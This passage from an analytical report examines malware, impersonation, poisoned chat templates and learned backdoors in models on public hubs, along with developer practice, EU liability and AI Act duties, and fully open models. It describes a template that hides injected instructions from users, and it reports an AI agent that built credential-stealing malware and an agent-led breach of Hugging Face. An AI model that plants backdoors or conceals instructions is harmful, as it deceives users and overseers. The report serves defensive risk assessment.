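For all these reasons, the true rate could be higher than 1.5 per million. A developer's chance of harm also depends on which models they choose. If the hospital picked 20 repositories at random, its chance of including one of the five would be about 3 in 100,000, but developers don't pick at random. The five averaged fewer than 500 downloads each, while *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) lists a text classifier with more than 655,000. That classifier is one of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as vulnerable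 or suspicious, which is not the same as a confirmed attack. A hospital that takes ResNet-50 from a well-known publisher probably runs a much smaller risk than average, and someone who tries an "uncensored" model from a new account runs a larger one.

Download counts are also a poor measure of the number of victims, though the title of Düzgün's article suggests otherwise. One person may download a file several times, and some downloads are automated, because companies copy large parts of the hub and researchers fetch models to scan them. Ali and Case (2026) describe a malicious model in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that they caught within an hour of its upload. It already had 126 downloads, many of them presumably automated.

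### Counts from other scans

Ali and Case ran newly uploaded models on isolated machines and recorded what each one did. Of 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, 41 behaved maliciously, but the researchers considered only two to be real-world malware. One of the two posed as Alibaba's Qwen2 and gave a remote attacker control of the computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this model had been online for three days and that Hugging Face's scanners had raised no alarm. By 19 August, Ali and Case had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two that were real malware. That makes four real attacks in 329,164 models, or about 12 per million.

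This is eight times Malspark's rate, partly because Ali and Case examined many models before Hugging Face could remove them. The estimate rests on only four cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 31 per million. Their system also misses some malicious files. In a sample of 10,000 models, other scanners raised 565 alarms. Eight were justified, and Ali and Case's system had caught five of those.

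They found nothing malicious among 30,000 models on ModelScope, a Chinese hub, and 10,000 on Kaggle. If people uploaded malicious files of every kind, including tests, as often there as on Hugging Face, the sample should have contained about 16, so people who upload tests, at least, seem to prefer Hugging Face. The sample is too small to show whether real attackers avoid the other two hubs, because at 12 attacks per million models, 40,000 models would contain half an attack on average.

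An earlier study, *Models Are Codes* (2024), scanned a copy of Hugging Face kept by the Chinese company Ant Group and found malicious code in 91 of 705,991 models and 9 of 176,386 datasets. The rate for models was about 129 per million, or about 159 per million excluding the nearly one-fifth of model repositories that were empty. The share of malicious files generally rose over time and was highest in the first half of 2024.

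*Canary*, an undated audit by an unnamed author, reports 24 dangerous chat templates among 185,000 GGUF models, many more than Hodgkinson or Düzgün found. Twenty contain code that could run on the user's machine. The other four only change the model's answers. One of these four adds a link to the conversation and tells the model not to mention the hidden instructions, though the word "test" in the repository's name suggests an experiment.

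| Scan | Models examined | What the count includes | Number found | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Are Codes, up to July 2024 | 705,991 | Malicious code, including proofs of concept | 91 | 129 |
| Ali and Case, March to August 2026 | 329,164 | All malicious behaviour | 146 | 444 |
| Ali and Case, March to August 2026 | 329,164 | Real-world malware only | 4 | 12 |
| Canary, undated | 185,000 | Dangerous chat templates | 24 | 130 |
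| Düzgün, 26 November 2026 | 3,273,389 | Malicious GGUF models still online | 5 | 1.5 |

### Telling tests from attacks

Tests probably account for most of the gap between 444 and 12 per million in Ali and Case's results. Security researchers and people hoping for a reward upload models with harmless payloads to see whether the hub's scanners catch them. For example, one model Ali and Case found ran a standard command that usually creates an empty file.

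Sometimes it is hard to tell what the uploader intended. *Models Are Codes* describes ten models from one account that were labeled "for research use" and carried a warning against downloading them. They still connected to outside servers, apparently in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, and gave whoever ran those servers control of the user's computer. One was called "baller10", a name similar to "baller423", an account where JFrog had earlier found a malicious model. The company ReversingLabs later found two more models of this type, one of them called "ballr7", which had apparently gone unnoticed for over eight months.

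Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that ReversingLabs' engineer thought the two models the company found looked like a proof of concept, since they didn't imitate a popular model or use a lookalike name. It also reports that JFrog's researchers pointed out that people who upload demonstrations usually avoid doing harm, whereas these models opened the user's machine to outsiders. Either way, a developer who opened one of the files would have been in the same danger.

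### Imitations of well-known models

Impersonation often accompanies malicious code, though none of these scans counts it separately. All four pieces of real malware that Ali and Case found were disguised as ordinary models or parts of models. Other reports from 2026 describe impersonation on a larger scale.

In May somebody copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and published it under a different account. The copied page had instructions to run a file, which on Windows downloaded software that stole browser passwords and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. The fake became the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) calls these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The downloads averaged nearly four a second,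 and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two formats that a program could easily generate. HiddenLayer also found six related repositories that another account had uploaded two weeks earlier.

Most of the developers Jiang and colleagues interviewed treated a high download count as a sign of trust. An attacker who can fake 200,000 downloads can exploit this trust by putting a malicious model at the top of the list that a newcomer sees first.

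A campaign that began in September imitated small versions of Qwen2. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, summarises an investigation by Pluto Security, which found 31 repositories under seven accounts. Together they had more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them from one repository that contained a script for mining cryptocurrency on the victim's computer instead of a model. The attacker hoped to reach servers with powerful graphics chips whose owners had allowed their software to run code supplied with a model.

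Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, so at least some of the downloads led to infections. Nine machines, probably from one cluster, started mining at the same moment and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days.

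In November JFrog traced a third campaign to an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model, uploaded on 24 November, whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published that machine's secrets on Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second fake model, which had no weights and triggered no warning. JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, so Malspark's scan two days later could not include them.

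Only two of those 13 repositories were finished malicious models, and the rest were trial runs or places to store stolen data. Together with the 31 fake Qwen2 repositories, HiddenLayer's seven, Malspark's five and Ali and Case's four, the reports cover 49 malicious model repositories in 2026. That is about 15 for every million repositories on the hub in November, close to Ali and Case's rate. The total is a minimum because it includes only repositories that somebody found and wrote about. It excludes the Roblox campaign's 201 repositories.

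None of these attackers is known to have broken into the account of the publisher they imitated. The hospital could have avoided the fakes by checking that a model came from OpenAI's or Alibaba's own account.

### Learned backdoors and poisoned datasets

These scans and incident reports record no learned backdoors in models that people used, and no deliberate poisoning of the examples in a public dataset. The malicious datasets they describe carried code. All nine in *Models Are Codes* had harmful loading scripts, which are programs that prepare a dataset for use, and one script stole passwords from the Chrome browser. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the July break-in at Hugging Face also began with a dataset that carried code, and the company found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets.

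Researchers have planted many learned backdoors to show that such attacks are possible. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) lists demonstrations ranging from poisoned web pages to the small add-on weights people share to adapt a model. Paxton-Fear's programming model and AISLE's five models are also demonstrations.

A few real events come close. The intern whom ByteDance reportedly dismissed had interfered with a training run, but from inside the company. Booz Allen Hamilton's results for Chinese models looked suspicious but don't show that anything was inserted deliberately. The three models in Malspark's scan that reacted to a phrase in the user's message came closest in effect. A learned backdoor would have behaved in much the same way, but their trigger was in a template that anyone could read and replace.

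### Do attackers prefer easier methods?

One explanation for the lack of cases is that learned backdoors are rarely worth the trouble. Paxton-Fear's demonstration suggests that planting one is quick and cheap. But the attacker must then offer a model good enough for people to keep using, and get the trigger into the model's input once it is in use. The attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models made money without a working model. Someone who wanted money from the hospital could copy its patient records as soon as an employee opened a malicious file. A classifier that misreads marked X-rays earns the attacker nothing until they find a way to profit from a wrong diagnosis.

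There is also some direct evidence of what attackers work on. JFrog's AI agent leaked data that included its task list and showed that it was also running a fake login server and a network for disguising internet traffic. ThreatRoundup's summary mentions no attempt to train a backdoor into a model. Whoever ran the account in Malspark's scan edited a template to get behaviour that depended on a trigger, instead of training anything.

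### Or do learned backdoors go unseen?

The other explanation is that nobody would have noticed an attack hidden in a model's learned weights. Load-time malware can be recognised from commands in a model's files or from what the computer does when it opens them, such as connecting to an unknown server. The scans looked for signs like these or for doctored templates, not for anything in the learned weights. Ali and Case's system reports a model only when it does something harmful to the computer, so an X-ray classifier that gave wrong answers on marked images would pass, and those answers would look like ordinary mistakes.

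The tools for a direct search are new, and few people have been looking. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for some cases in which someone has a model's weights but not its training data. Hughes and colleagues later wrote, in July 2026, that researchers had not investigated defences for people in this position, which is somewhat overstated given the earlier scanner.

The attackers in these reports may also differ from those who would use a learned backdoor. Most are criminals who want many victims quickly and don't mind losing an account. A learned backdoor would suit an intelligence service or a disloyal employee with one target, who could wait for years and would try to avoid being detected and counted.

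A short calculation shows how much the lack of discoveries can prove. If $N$ models contain a learned backdoor and each has a chance $d$ of being discovered in a given year, the chance that nobody discovers any of them is

$$P = (1 - d)^N$$

Suppose one in 100,000 models on Hugging Face, or 33 in total, had a backdoor. If each backdoor had a 10% chance of being discovered in a given year, the chance of a year with no discoveries would be only 3%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be 72%. Nobody knows the real chance of discovery, but it must be higher for a popular model that many people test than for an obscure one. The lack of cases is therefore moderate evidence that learned backdoors are uncommon in the most closely studied models, and very weak evidence about the rest.

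The preference for easier methods seems the better explanation for ordinary criminals, because their motives and some of their working materials are known. There is hardly any evidence either way for patient attackers with a particular target.

### Observations that would help to decide

The most useful evidence would come from a systematic search with a detector whose success rate is known. Suppose someone ran Microsoft's scanner on 10,000 widely used language models, investigated every alarm and found no real backdoor. If the scanner caught attackers' fixed-response backdoors as often as it caught the researchers' own (36 of 41), fewer than about one model in 2,900 would have such a backdoor, with 95% confidence. That would support the view that attackers prefer easier methods. Even a few confirmed cases would support the opposite view, especially in models that had been online for years.

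How attackers react as the easier routes close would also help explain why backdoored weights have been absent. Recent versions of PyTorch, a common toolkit for running models, refuse by default to run commands hidden in pickle files. If attackers move on to chat templates, fake pages and code supplied with a model, as some already have, they probably still find learned backdoors unattractive. If backdoored weights start to appear instead, they were probably absent before because attackers had easier options. The change could be quick, since attackers took up template poisoning within a year of Hodgkinson's finding that nobody used it.

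Investigations of actual harm could also provide evidence. In the cases described here, investigators traced the damage to program code or a doctored template. Tracing a fraud or a series of misdiagnoses to a trigger in a model's weights would show that such attacks can escape every routine scan. A leaked or seized collection of attackers' tools that included poisoned training data would suggest the same.

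Poisoned datasets are even harder to confirm, because an investigator has to find the bad examples and also establish intent. If radiologists reread a public X-ray collection and found 300 labels wrong in the same direction, the cause could be an attack, one careless labeller or a faulty conversion program. Unless the collection's maintainers had recorded who changed each label and when, the radiologists would probably report the errors as mistakes, and no count of attacks would include them.

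## Whether developers weigh the risk, and who bears the loss

Nobody can tell the hospital how likely its X-ray model is to contain a learned backdoor, so a decision to borrow one rests on a rough judgement at best. The hospital might consider the harm tampering could do and accept the risk, or download the first model with good accuracy and never think about tampering. It may end up with the same model either way, but only a developer who had weighed the risk would change course if attacks became more common.

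### What practitioners reported in 2023

Grosse and colleagues recruited their 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. Of the practitioners, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models and 24.3% used none. About a third worked in companies with fewer than 50 employees, and 15.5% of the companies were in healthcare, so the sample includes organisations much like the hospital.

The practitioners relied less on public data. About 30% used none for training, and another 20% took less than a tenth of their training data from public sources. Only 18% took more than half from public sources or didn't know the share. Outsiders could directly access the training data of 6.6% of the practitioners. For 4.7%, outsiders could access the training data and also submit inputs to the finished model, which an attacker must do to trigger a backdoor.

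Grosse and colleagues argue from these figures that research assumes attackers have too much access to data, since few practitioners took 10% to 30% of their data from public sources, the share that most of the poisoning papers assume. The argument is sound for a company's own data but less reassuring about borrowed models because, as they point out, an attacker can tamper with a model that others later fine-tune without access to their data. Experiments since the survey have also succeeded with far smaller shares of poisoned data.

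The survey allows a rough test of whether practitioners weigh the risk of borrowing models and data. If they do, those who know most about security should borrow differently from the rest. Grosse and colleagues found no significant relationship between security knowledge and the use of either pre-trained models or public data. Practitioners who knew more about AI in general used less public data, as did those in companies with more AI experience, but these correlations were weak, and such companies may simply have more data of their own.

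This is weak evidence that security plays little part in the choice. Because Grosse and colleagues tested 56 relationships, they set a strict significance threshold to avoid chance findings. With about 200 complete answers, a correlation weaker than about 0.23 would not have met that threshold, so the study could have missed a modest effect of security knowledge.

### What developers worry about

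In a later survey, reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about risk. They questioned 50 "producers", who had published language models on Hugging Face, and 95 "consumers", whose public code used models from there. Each person picked the three reuse risks that concerned them most. The table shows eight of the eleven options.

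| Concern | Consumers | Producers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance that doesn't match the publisher's claims | 42.1% | 32.0% |
| Incomplete or unclear documentation | 31.6% | 18.0% |
| Results that others cannot reproduce | 25.3% | 28.0% |
| Breach of a licence | 23.2% | 14.0% |
| Hidden biases | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Contaminated training data | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Security flaws in weights or code | 18.9% | 22.0% |
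| Dataset provenance | 9.5% | 12.0% |

Security came seventh of eleven among consumers. More of them may care about it than the 18.9% who picked it, since that figure leaves out anyone who would have ranked it fourth. Some respondents who picked "contaminated training data" may also have had poisoning in mind, although in machine learning the phrase often means that test questions have leaked into the training data. Producers picked contamination more often than consumers did, perhaps because they know more about how people assemble datasets, but in groups this small the difference could be chance.

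Consumers also reported that they most often confirm which base model they are using by reading the tags and model card on the hub (40.0%), followed by reading academic papers (34.7%) and considering the organisation's reputation (24.2%). Only 14.7% audited the model or inspected its weights, and 11.6% did nothing. Uploaders can write anything in tags and model cards, and the attacker who imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter copied its whole page.

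The 14.7% is 14 of 95 people. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. It wasn't random, because Ajibode and colleagues chose most of the consumers they invited for their recent activity, and only about 5% of invited consumers and 7% of invited producers replied. People who answer a survey about model supply chains are probably more interested in the subject than those who don't, which would make the real share of auditors lower. An audit meant to confirm which models a model was derived from also may not check for backdoors.

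Some respondents do take it into account when important information about a model is missing. Consumers search other sites, run small experiments or switch to another model. One respondent avoids uncertain models in production or similar settings and uses them "only as an experimental baseline". These precautions are mostly meant to avoid models that work badly, but a developer who rejects every poorly documented model will also avoid some that have been tampered with.

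### Flagged models in public code

Nguyen and colleagues examined developers' code rather than relying on what developers say they do. They searched GitHub for the names of the 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026, and found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 public repositories. They also found 657 flagged models in demonstration apps on Hugging Face, and 136 that had served as the starting point for 419 other models.

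Mentions of flagged models are weak evidence that thousands of developers ignore warnings. A flag is an automatic label, and file scanners raise many false alarms. The model that appeared most often, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. A model's name in a repository also doesn't show that anyone runs the code, or that a company has put it into a product. Some developers may have written their code before Protect AI flagged the model.

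The study also has no comparison group. If developers paid attention to flags, a flagged model should appear in less code than an unflagged model of the same age, type and popularity. Nguyen and colleagues didn't count unflagged models, so 22.1% could be a high rate of use, a low one, or the rate we would expect if nobody looked at the flags.

After removing test files, the researchers traced how 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories used the flagged names. None of the recurring patterns included checking a fingerprint, confirming the publisher or cleaning the file before loading it. When programs did check a condition before loading, it was a practical one, such as whether a copy was already on the disk.

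Nguyen and colleagues then examined 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model, and judged that 553 lacked the protection relevant to the flag. In 272 of these, the developer had called a function that offered no such protection, and in 261 the developer had left out or switched off a protection that was available. The second number may be too high because it includes programs that don't mention PyTorch's safe-loading option, which recent versions turn on by default.

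The flags in this closer analysis concerned code that might run when a program loads or uses the model, and none were for backdoors. The study is therefore good evidence that developers seldom add their own defences against malicious code, but it provides little evidence about what they do about learned backdoors.

### Less information about training data

Developers who want to weigh the risk have less information than they used to. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined the most downloaded models on Hugging Face in each week from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted only downloads of models less than a year old, to exclude repeated automatic downloads of older models. The table groups those downloads by what the model's maker had disclosed about its training data.

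| Period | Training data disclosed and available | Training data not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2022 | 79.3% | 9.8% |
| 2023 | 58.5% | 23.4% |
| 2024 | 53.5% | 31.6% |
| 2025, to August | 39.8% | 43.1% |

These are shares of downloads, so they reflect what users chose as well as what makers published. In the early years people mostly downloaded small models that encode text, such as BERT, trained on well-known public datasets. They have since moved to large models that generate text, images and video, whose makers tend to keep their data secret. The figures could therefore have fallen this far even if no individual maker had become more secretive. The lack of disclosure hasn't stopped people from downloading the models.

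Models published by companies accounted for 69.2% of downloads up to 2022 and 37.0% in 2025, while the share for unaffiliated individuals rose from 16.5% to 38.7%. Three of the groups that repackage other people's models, for example by rounding the weights, accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models made between August 2024 and August 2025. A developer who trusts the laboratory that trained a model may therefore be downloading a copy that somebody else has altered.

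Ajibode and colleagues found that publishers are often in the same position as their users. One producer wrote that "we often don't even know what is in the base models".

### Sensible neglect

Ignoring a small risk can be a reasonable decision. At Ali and Case's rate of about 12 real attacks per million new models, a developer who opened 20 of them at random would have about one chance in 4,000 of opening malware. Models that fall short of their publishers' claims are far more common, so developers can reasonably worry about those first. Skipping a check that doesn't work is also reasonable. No reliable detector exists for backdoors in image classifiers, so the hospital could spend a week inspecting its model's weights and learn almost nothing.

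This explains quite well why only one consumer in seven inspects weights, but not why developers skip precautions that take almost no effort. Specifying the exact version of a model takes one extra line of code, yet few of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues studied included it. A developer who had considered the risk and found it small would still have little reason to leave that line out. Most developers who leave it out have probably never heard of the risk or never thought about it.

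The argument also needs a known risk. The counts give at least a rough figure for malicious code, but there is no figure for learned backdoors, so a developer who treats that risk as negligible is guessing.

### Publishers whose care users cannot see

George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, offers another explanation. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth $4,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $7,000. An owner who values a good car at $8,000 won't sell at that price. Once such owners withdraw, only bad cars are left, and buyers lower their offers to $4,000. Good cars go unsold even though they are worth more to buyers than to their owners.

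Models on a hub are mostly free, so publishers compete for users instead of money. Careful publishers spend time tracing their data, checking it and documenting what they did. If users can't tell this work from a careless publisher's assurances, it attracts no extra users, and some publishers will stop doing it. In a survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 22% of producers fully documented more than 80% of their models, and nearly two thirds said lack of time often or always hindered documentation.

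*What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang et al., 2024) found a strong correlation between how well a model was documented and how popular it was. This suggests that users do prefer well-documented models, although well-known laboratories may simply have both more users and more staff to write documentation. Thorough documentation can also be false, and users have few ways to check what it says about training data.

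Akerlof described several ways markets cope with hidden quality, including guarantees and brand names. Free models rarely come with guarantees, because common open licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 disclaim warranties. Brand names do help, and the practitioners Jiang and colleagues interviewed trusted models from Google and Meta. But brand names help with a smaller share of downloads now that individuals publish so many of the models people use.

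Most of those interviewees relied on popularity, which serves as a substitute for a brand, but researchers disagree about how much it matters. In the 2026 survey, only 13.9% of consumers rated download figures as critical to their choice, and 8.3% rated likes as critical. Yet Jones and colleagues found that more popular models had more models descended from them. Developers may underestimate the influence of popularity, since it affects which models a hub shows them.

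### Losses that fall on other people

Developers also have less reason to be careful when someone else would be harmed. If an attacker's mark makes the hospital's model miss a collapsed lung, the patient is injured. The hospital may have to pay compensation, but only if someone discovers why the scan was misread. That is hard because a backdoor's error looks like any other mistake. The publisher gave the model away and will probably never hear about the case.

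The survey of consumers partly fits this explanation, because poor performance, missing documentation and licence problems all cause trouble for the developer directly, and all three ranked above security. But everyone in the field has also met these problems, so we would expect much the same ranking if developers were sensibly neglecting security. A better test would compare developers who bear the losses their models cause with similar developers who don't. None of the three studies of practitioners did this.

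Sharing a parent model makes the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same one, and a thorough $5,000 test of it would save each hospital an expected $50. No hospital would gain by paying for the test alone, although together they would save an expected $50,000.

It also makes the losses arrive together. Suppose each of the 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance of having a backdoored model. If they use unrelated models, about ten of them will have one, and the number will nearly always be between 4 and 17. If they all use the same model, there is a 99% chance that none has a backdoor and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average is ten in both cases, but the standard deviations are very different:

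$$\sqrt{N p (1-p)} \approx 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad N \sqrt{p(1-p)} \approx 99$$

where $N$ is the number of hospitals and $p$ the chance of a backdoor. An insurer could cover the first group fairly easily by charging each hospital a tenth of a percent of the total loss it expects across the group. The second group would bring it no claims for years and then, perhaps, a thousand at once.

Real cases will usually fall between these extremes, because fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor at some hospitals and leave it intact at others. Fine-tuned models can still inherit problems from the original. Nguyen and colleagues found 24 models fine-tuned from one flagged text classifier, and only four had moved to the safer Safetensors format.

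The three explanations can all be true at once. Much of the failure to inspect weights is probably sensible neglect, but lack of information or attention better explains why developers skip precautions that take little effort. It is harder to judge from surveys how much it matters that others bear the loss, but liability law can do most about this cause.

### Who pays when a borrowed model does harm

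The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market or into use after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

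Suppose a company builds an X-ray classifier on a free model from a hub and sells it to hospitals, and the model turns out to contain a backdoor. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so a hobbyist who published the model would not be liable under it, but the company would. The company's liability to an injured patient isn't reduced because an outsider planted the backdoor, though it could try to recover the money from that person. A company that sells products built on borrowed models therefore has a strong reason to care where they came from.

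The company could argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This may be true of some learned backdoors. But the test is what anyone could have discovered with that knowledge, so a small company could not use this defence just because it had too few scans to run a known method. Member states can also restrict the defence.

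It is less clear whether the directive covers a hospital that builds its own classifier. Its definition of a manufacturer includes those who make a product for their own use, but only in the course of a commercial activity, and courts may disagree about whether a public hospital's work counts. If it doesn't, the patient would have to rely on national malpractice law, under which liability usually depends on whether the hospital took reasonable care.

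The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not purely financial losses. If a bank used a backdoored model to approve loans, as in the example by Goldwasser and colleagues, neither the bank nor its shareholders could claim under the directive. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people who claim that an AI system harmed them through somebody's fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

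In the United States, such claims depend mostly on each state's negligence and product liability law. In any country, a developer who tries to recover its losses from the publisher of a free model is likely to find that the licence provides the model "as is" or that the publisher is an anonymous account.

Liability rules help victims only if someone traces the harm to the model, so a directive that makes cases easier to win does not help a patient who never learns that the model had a backdoor.

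### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to prevent harm before anyone has to sue. Its duties apply in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Full roll-out is now expected by 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the amendments into account.

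Four of the Act's duties matter most for borrowed components.

| Duty in the 2024 Act | Who must comply | Main limit or exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the system against poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components (Article 15) | Providers of high-risk systems | Only "where appropriate" |
| Manage training data properly, including knowing its origin (Article 10) | Providers of high-risk systems that they train | Data used to train a borrowed model may be unavailable |
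| Agree in writing what information and help a supplier will give (Article 25) | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | Free and open-source components, except general-purpose models |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training (Article 53) | Makers of general-purpose models | Models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have two more years |

The first three duties are not yet in force. According to the European Commission, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex. For medical devices and other products that already have their own safety rules, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A company selling an X-ray classifier in December 2026 therefore has no duty under the AI Act to guard against poisoning, though it must still follow the rules for medical devices.

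When Article 15 takes effect, much will depend on the words "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider them crucial because not every attack is possible against every system. They are right that a company that trains only on its own closed data has less need to guard against poisoned web pages. But the same words let a company decide that checking a borrowed model isn't appropriate, and a regulator with no reliable test for backdoors would find that hard to dispute.

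The exemption in Article 25 is directly relevant to the hospital's case. A company that buys a component for a high-risk system must get a written agreement from the supplier, but one that downloads a free ResNet-50 needs no agreement. The exemption has a practical purpose, since volunteers would probably stop publishing if every user could demand paperwork from them. As a result, the Act secures the least information about the components whose makers are hardest to trace. The company must still meet its own duties under Article 15, whatever components it uses.

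The high-risk rules may not apply to a hospital that makes a classifier only for its own patients. For medical devices, those rules depend on whether an outside body must assess the device, and EU law lets health institutions make some devices for their own use under lighter requirements.

Makers of general-purpose models have had to publish training summaries for new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation duties but not from this one. The summary has to list the main datasets and describe the other sources, including the websites from which the maker collected the most material. Like a bill of materials, it would be useful once someone had found that a listed dataset was poisoned. It would not help anyone find 250 poisoned pages on obscure websites. The maker of an image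 classifier such as ResNet-50 doesn't have to publish a summary, because the classifier isn't a general-purpose model.

### Rules about origin, and official advice

American restrictions on Chinese models also create a duty to check a model's ancestry. The Homeland Security order covers products built on DeepSeek's models as well, so a supplier to a civilian agency has to know which models its own descends from. Many would struggle to find out. Only 31.4% of the consumers that Ajibode and colleagues surveyed had managed to trace a model further back than its immediate parent. An honest supplier could break the order without knowing. The order doesn't require anyone to test models from other sources for tampering.

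In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance that names data poisoning among the threats a maker should consider when applying to sell an AI medical device. The guidance is not legally binding, but a company that wants to sell its device has good reason to follow it.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and several foreign partners published more detailed guidance on protecting the data used in AI systems. It recommends that organisations use reliable sources, record where their data came from, and use cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. It also warns about the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. A hospital could follow most of this advice without any extra scans, though hashes and signatures would not reveal poison that was there from the start.

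The British government's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, from January 2025, comes closest to asking developers to weigh the risk. Under the code, an organisation that has to use a poorly documented or poorly secured model should assess the risk, put other protections in place and be able to justify its choice in writing, for example because no other supplier was available. Developers should also rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. For the hospital, the written part might take an afternoon and fill a page. It would give the model's publisher and exact version, the alternatives the hospital rejected and why, and what a radiologist should do if the software's output seems to conflict with the scan.

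## What safer sources cost, with a break-even calculation

A developer who justifies using a borrowed model in writing has to explain why they rejected the alternatives, and the usual reason is cost. A safer source can cost millions of dollars or considerably reduce quality for a large language model, but it may cost very little for an image classifier like the hospital's. The estimates below again assume that a chip rents for $2 an hour, unless a source gives its own price.

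### Fully open language models

The best-documented fully open models are the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Training the first 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Users download the model for free but give up quality.

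The table compares Olmo 3.1, an improved version of Olmo 3, with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 and the first version of the Swiss model Apertus. Ettinger and colleagues reported all the scores, which are out of 100.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 (32 billion weights) | Apertus, first version (70 billion) | Qwen 3 (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 0.1 | 70.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
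| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 27.9 | 67.3 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 26.0 | 37.3 |

Olmo 3.1 scored ten points below Qwen 3 32B on science and seven below on programming, but higher on mathematics and instruction following. The comparison is a year old, and even then much larger open-weight models were stronger than Qwen 3. The mathematics test put Apertus at a disadvantage because it answered directly, while the other two models could reason at length first.

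The 70-billion-weight Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, that took about 4.4 million GPU hours, or $9 million. Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026, again in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) lists image and audio input and better reasoning among the changes. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus is closing the gap with its rivals but remains weak on key tasks. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the announcement by CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre, that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". It is good enough for some work. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents, and a newsroom in Basel runs it locally to search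 parliamentary transcripts.

Small models lose little or no quality by being fully open. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion weights for each token and matches or beats open-weight models that use a similar number. Ai2's newest release is a set of five small models. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest has 2.7 billion weights and took about a week to train on 16 servers with eight GPUs each. That is about 21,500 GPU hours, or $43,000 at $2 an hour, although GPUs this new rent for more.

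A developer who needs the strongest downloadable model has no fully open option. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 report, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. None came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

### What users can do with the training data

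Users of a fully open model can search its training data and, with enough computing power, remove part of it and retrain the model. Ai2 says outside researchers have used its published data and models to find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge. Both kinds of problem are much harder to trace when the data is secret, though neither is a planted backdoor.

Inspecting a published dataset works best when people already have a clue, such as a trigger phrase. Without one, a user would have to read the whole dataset. Olmo 3's pre-training data has nearly 6 trillion tokens, which would take one person reading day and night more than 30,000 years. Publishing a dataset doesn't remove any poison that outsiders planted in it, and anyone who repeats the training on the same data will probably reproduce any resulting backdoor.

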